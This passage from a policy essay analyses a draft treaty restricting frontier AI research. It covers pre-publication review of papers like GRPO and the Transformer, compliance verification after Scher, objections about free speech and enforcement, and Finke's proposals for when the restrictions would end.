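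DeepSeekMath contains both an application and a general method. Mathematics might pass as a specialised subject, but Shao and colleagues also introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO, which OpenAI had used two years earlier to make GPT-3 follow instructions. They also suggested ways to make reinforcement learning more effective in general. A competent reviewer should have noticed that these parts of the work were not specific to mathematics. The draft's other rules might also have applied to the project, since training a model with seven billion parameters on 500 billion word-pieces takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, enough to require approval. However, GRPO was used in a separate and almost certainly smaller training run, so inspectors might never have seen it.

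Review before publication could therefore have caught FlashAttention and GRPO, and possibly the Transformer, but not byte-pair encoding. The Transformer and byte-pair encoding papers, which would probably have passed, both came before 2020, when researchers still tested general ideas on narrow tasks. The line between general and applied research would be easier to draw now, because most research on general methods openly concerns language models. A treaty might make it harder again by giving researchers a reason to describe general methods as applications.

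These four papers were chosen because they turned out to matter, so they don't show how often a reviewer would wrongly flag harmless work. Suppose 25 of 10,000 applied papers would advance general AI. A reviewer who caught 80 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would stop 20 important papers and about 500 harmless ones. A reviewer strict enough to stop the Transformer would probably also have stopped rival designs that turned out to matter less.

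### Checking that researchers comply

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance but takes no position on which research to restrict. Eight of them deal with secret projects, twelve with organisations known to do related work, and five with the use of registered chips. The other three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

One of the 28 is review before publication. Another would require researchers to register their plans before starting. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, and to make deliberate ones harder to excuse, but warns that it is hard to predict where research will lead. A reviewer would also know less at registration than just before publication. For example, before the experiments, the Transformer was only a proposal to remove the recurrent network from a translation program.

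Both kinds of review would apply only to organisations and researchers considered high-risk. Google and DeepSeek would surely qualify. The Edinburgh University group behind byte-pair encoding probably would not, so even a perfect reviewer might never have seen its paper. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The company staff are much easier to monitor, but a technique from applied research could come from any of the conference attendees, or from someone in neither group.

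Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is an American financial regulator that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. For known organisations, Scher prefers software that scans their code and alerts human inspectors only when it finds something suspicious. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods, so that a secret project could not use registered chips to scale up its discoveries.

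The treaty's main weakness is small hidden clusters. Eight H100s were enough for about half of Barnett's techniques, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Automation makes the problem worse. A secret project once needed rare experts who might reveal it, but as AI systems take over the research, it may need only chips and a copy of a capable model. However, people object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers.

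### Objections and replies

Scientists could object to governments deciding what they may study, teach and publish. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and defend it only as necessary to prevent superintelligence. They point out that since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, and that the government can also forbid inventors to disclose their patent applications.

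These precedents are weaker than they look. Courts have not settled whether the nuclear rule violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could decide. Weapon designs are also easier to recognise than a general idea in a translation paper, and thousands of people already understand how to train language models. Scher and colleagues themselves describe precedents as evidence that a measure is feasible, not that it will work.

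Governments could also use these powers to spy on opponents or suppress legitimate research, as Scher acknowledges. The draft's defenders reply that superintelligence could threaten freedom more, by leaving between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That answer will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty.

The treaty would also reduce the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, arguing that no government would tolerate even a 10 per cent risk of extinction from any other technology. Existing models would remain available and applied research could continue, but applied researchers would have few new general methods to borrow, so the loss to medicine and science would probably grow each year.

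The draft answers the objection about enforcement least well. Scher and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, so the treaty needs both countries and eventually nearly all others. If a country persisted in building superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to agree to this. MIRI's *Summary* replies that political support can appear suddenly, for example after a near-disaster, and proposes starting with smaller steps such as emergency communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Those steps would be useful even without the full treaty, but they would not restrict any research.

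### How the restrictions would end

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving safety problems and experts agree that the methods work, but they leave the exact conditions open. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

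Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that defined when its purpose had been achieved. Most specify only how long they last or how a country can leave. Finke also compared several possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety and preparedness is a more accurate guide, but countries may disagree about whether it has happened. The absence of accidents is weak evidence of safety, because models below the limit could be harmless even if larger ones would not be.

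Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Countries could withdraw with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The short notice would let members respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up, but it would also leave them only four months to respond if another member withdrew to race ahead.

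A fixed end date would give companies a reason to prepare for it. How much they could prepare would depend on the research rules. Finke assumes a limit on computation only, so methods would keep improving. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling at the usual rate of threefold a year, it would fall 243-fold in five years. If Article VIII stopped everything except narrow research, and narrow research supplied 8 to 25 per cent of that progress, measured in logarithms, it would fall between 1.6-fold and 4-fold. This estimate assumes that reviewers would catch every general method, and that narrow research would stay as useful to general AI without large laboratories to develop its ideas.
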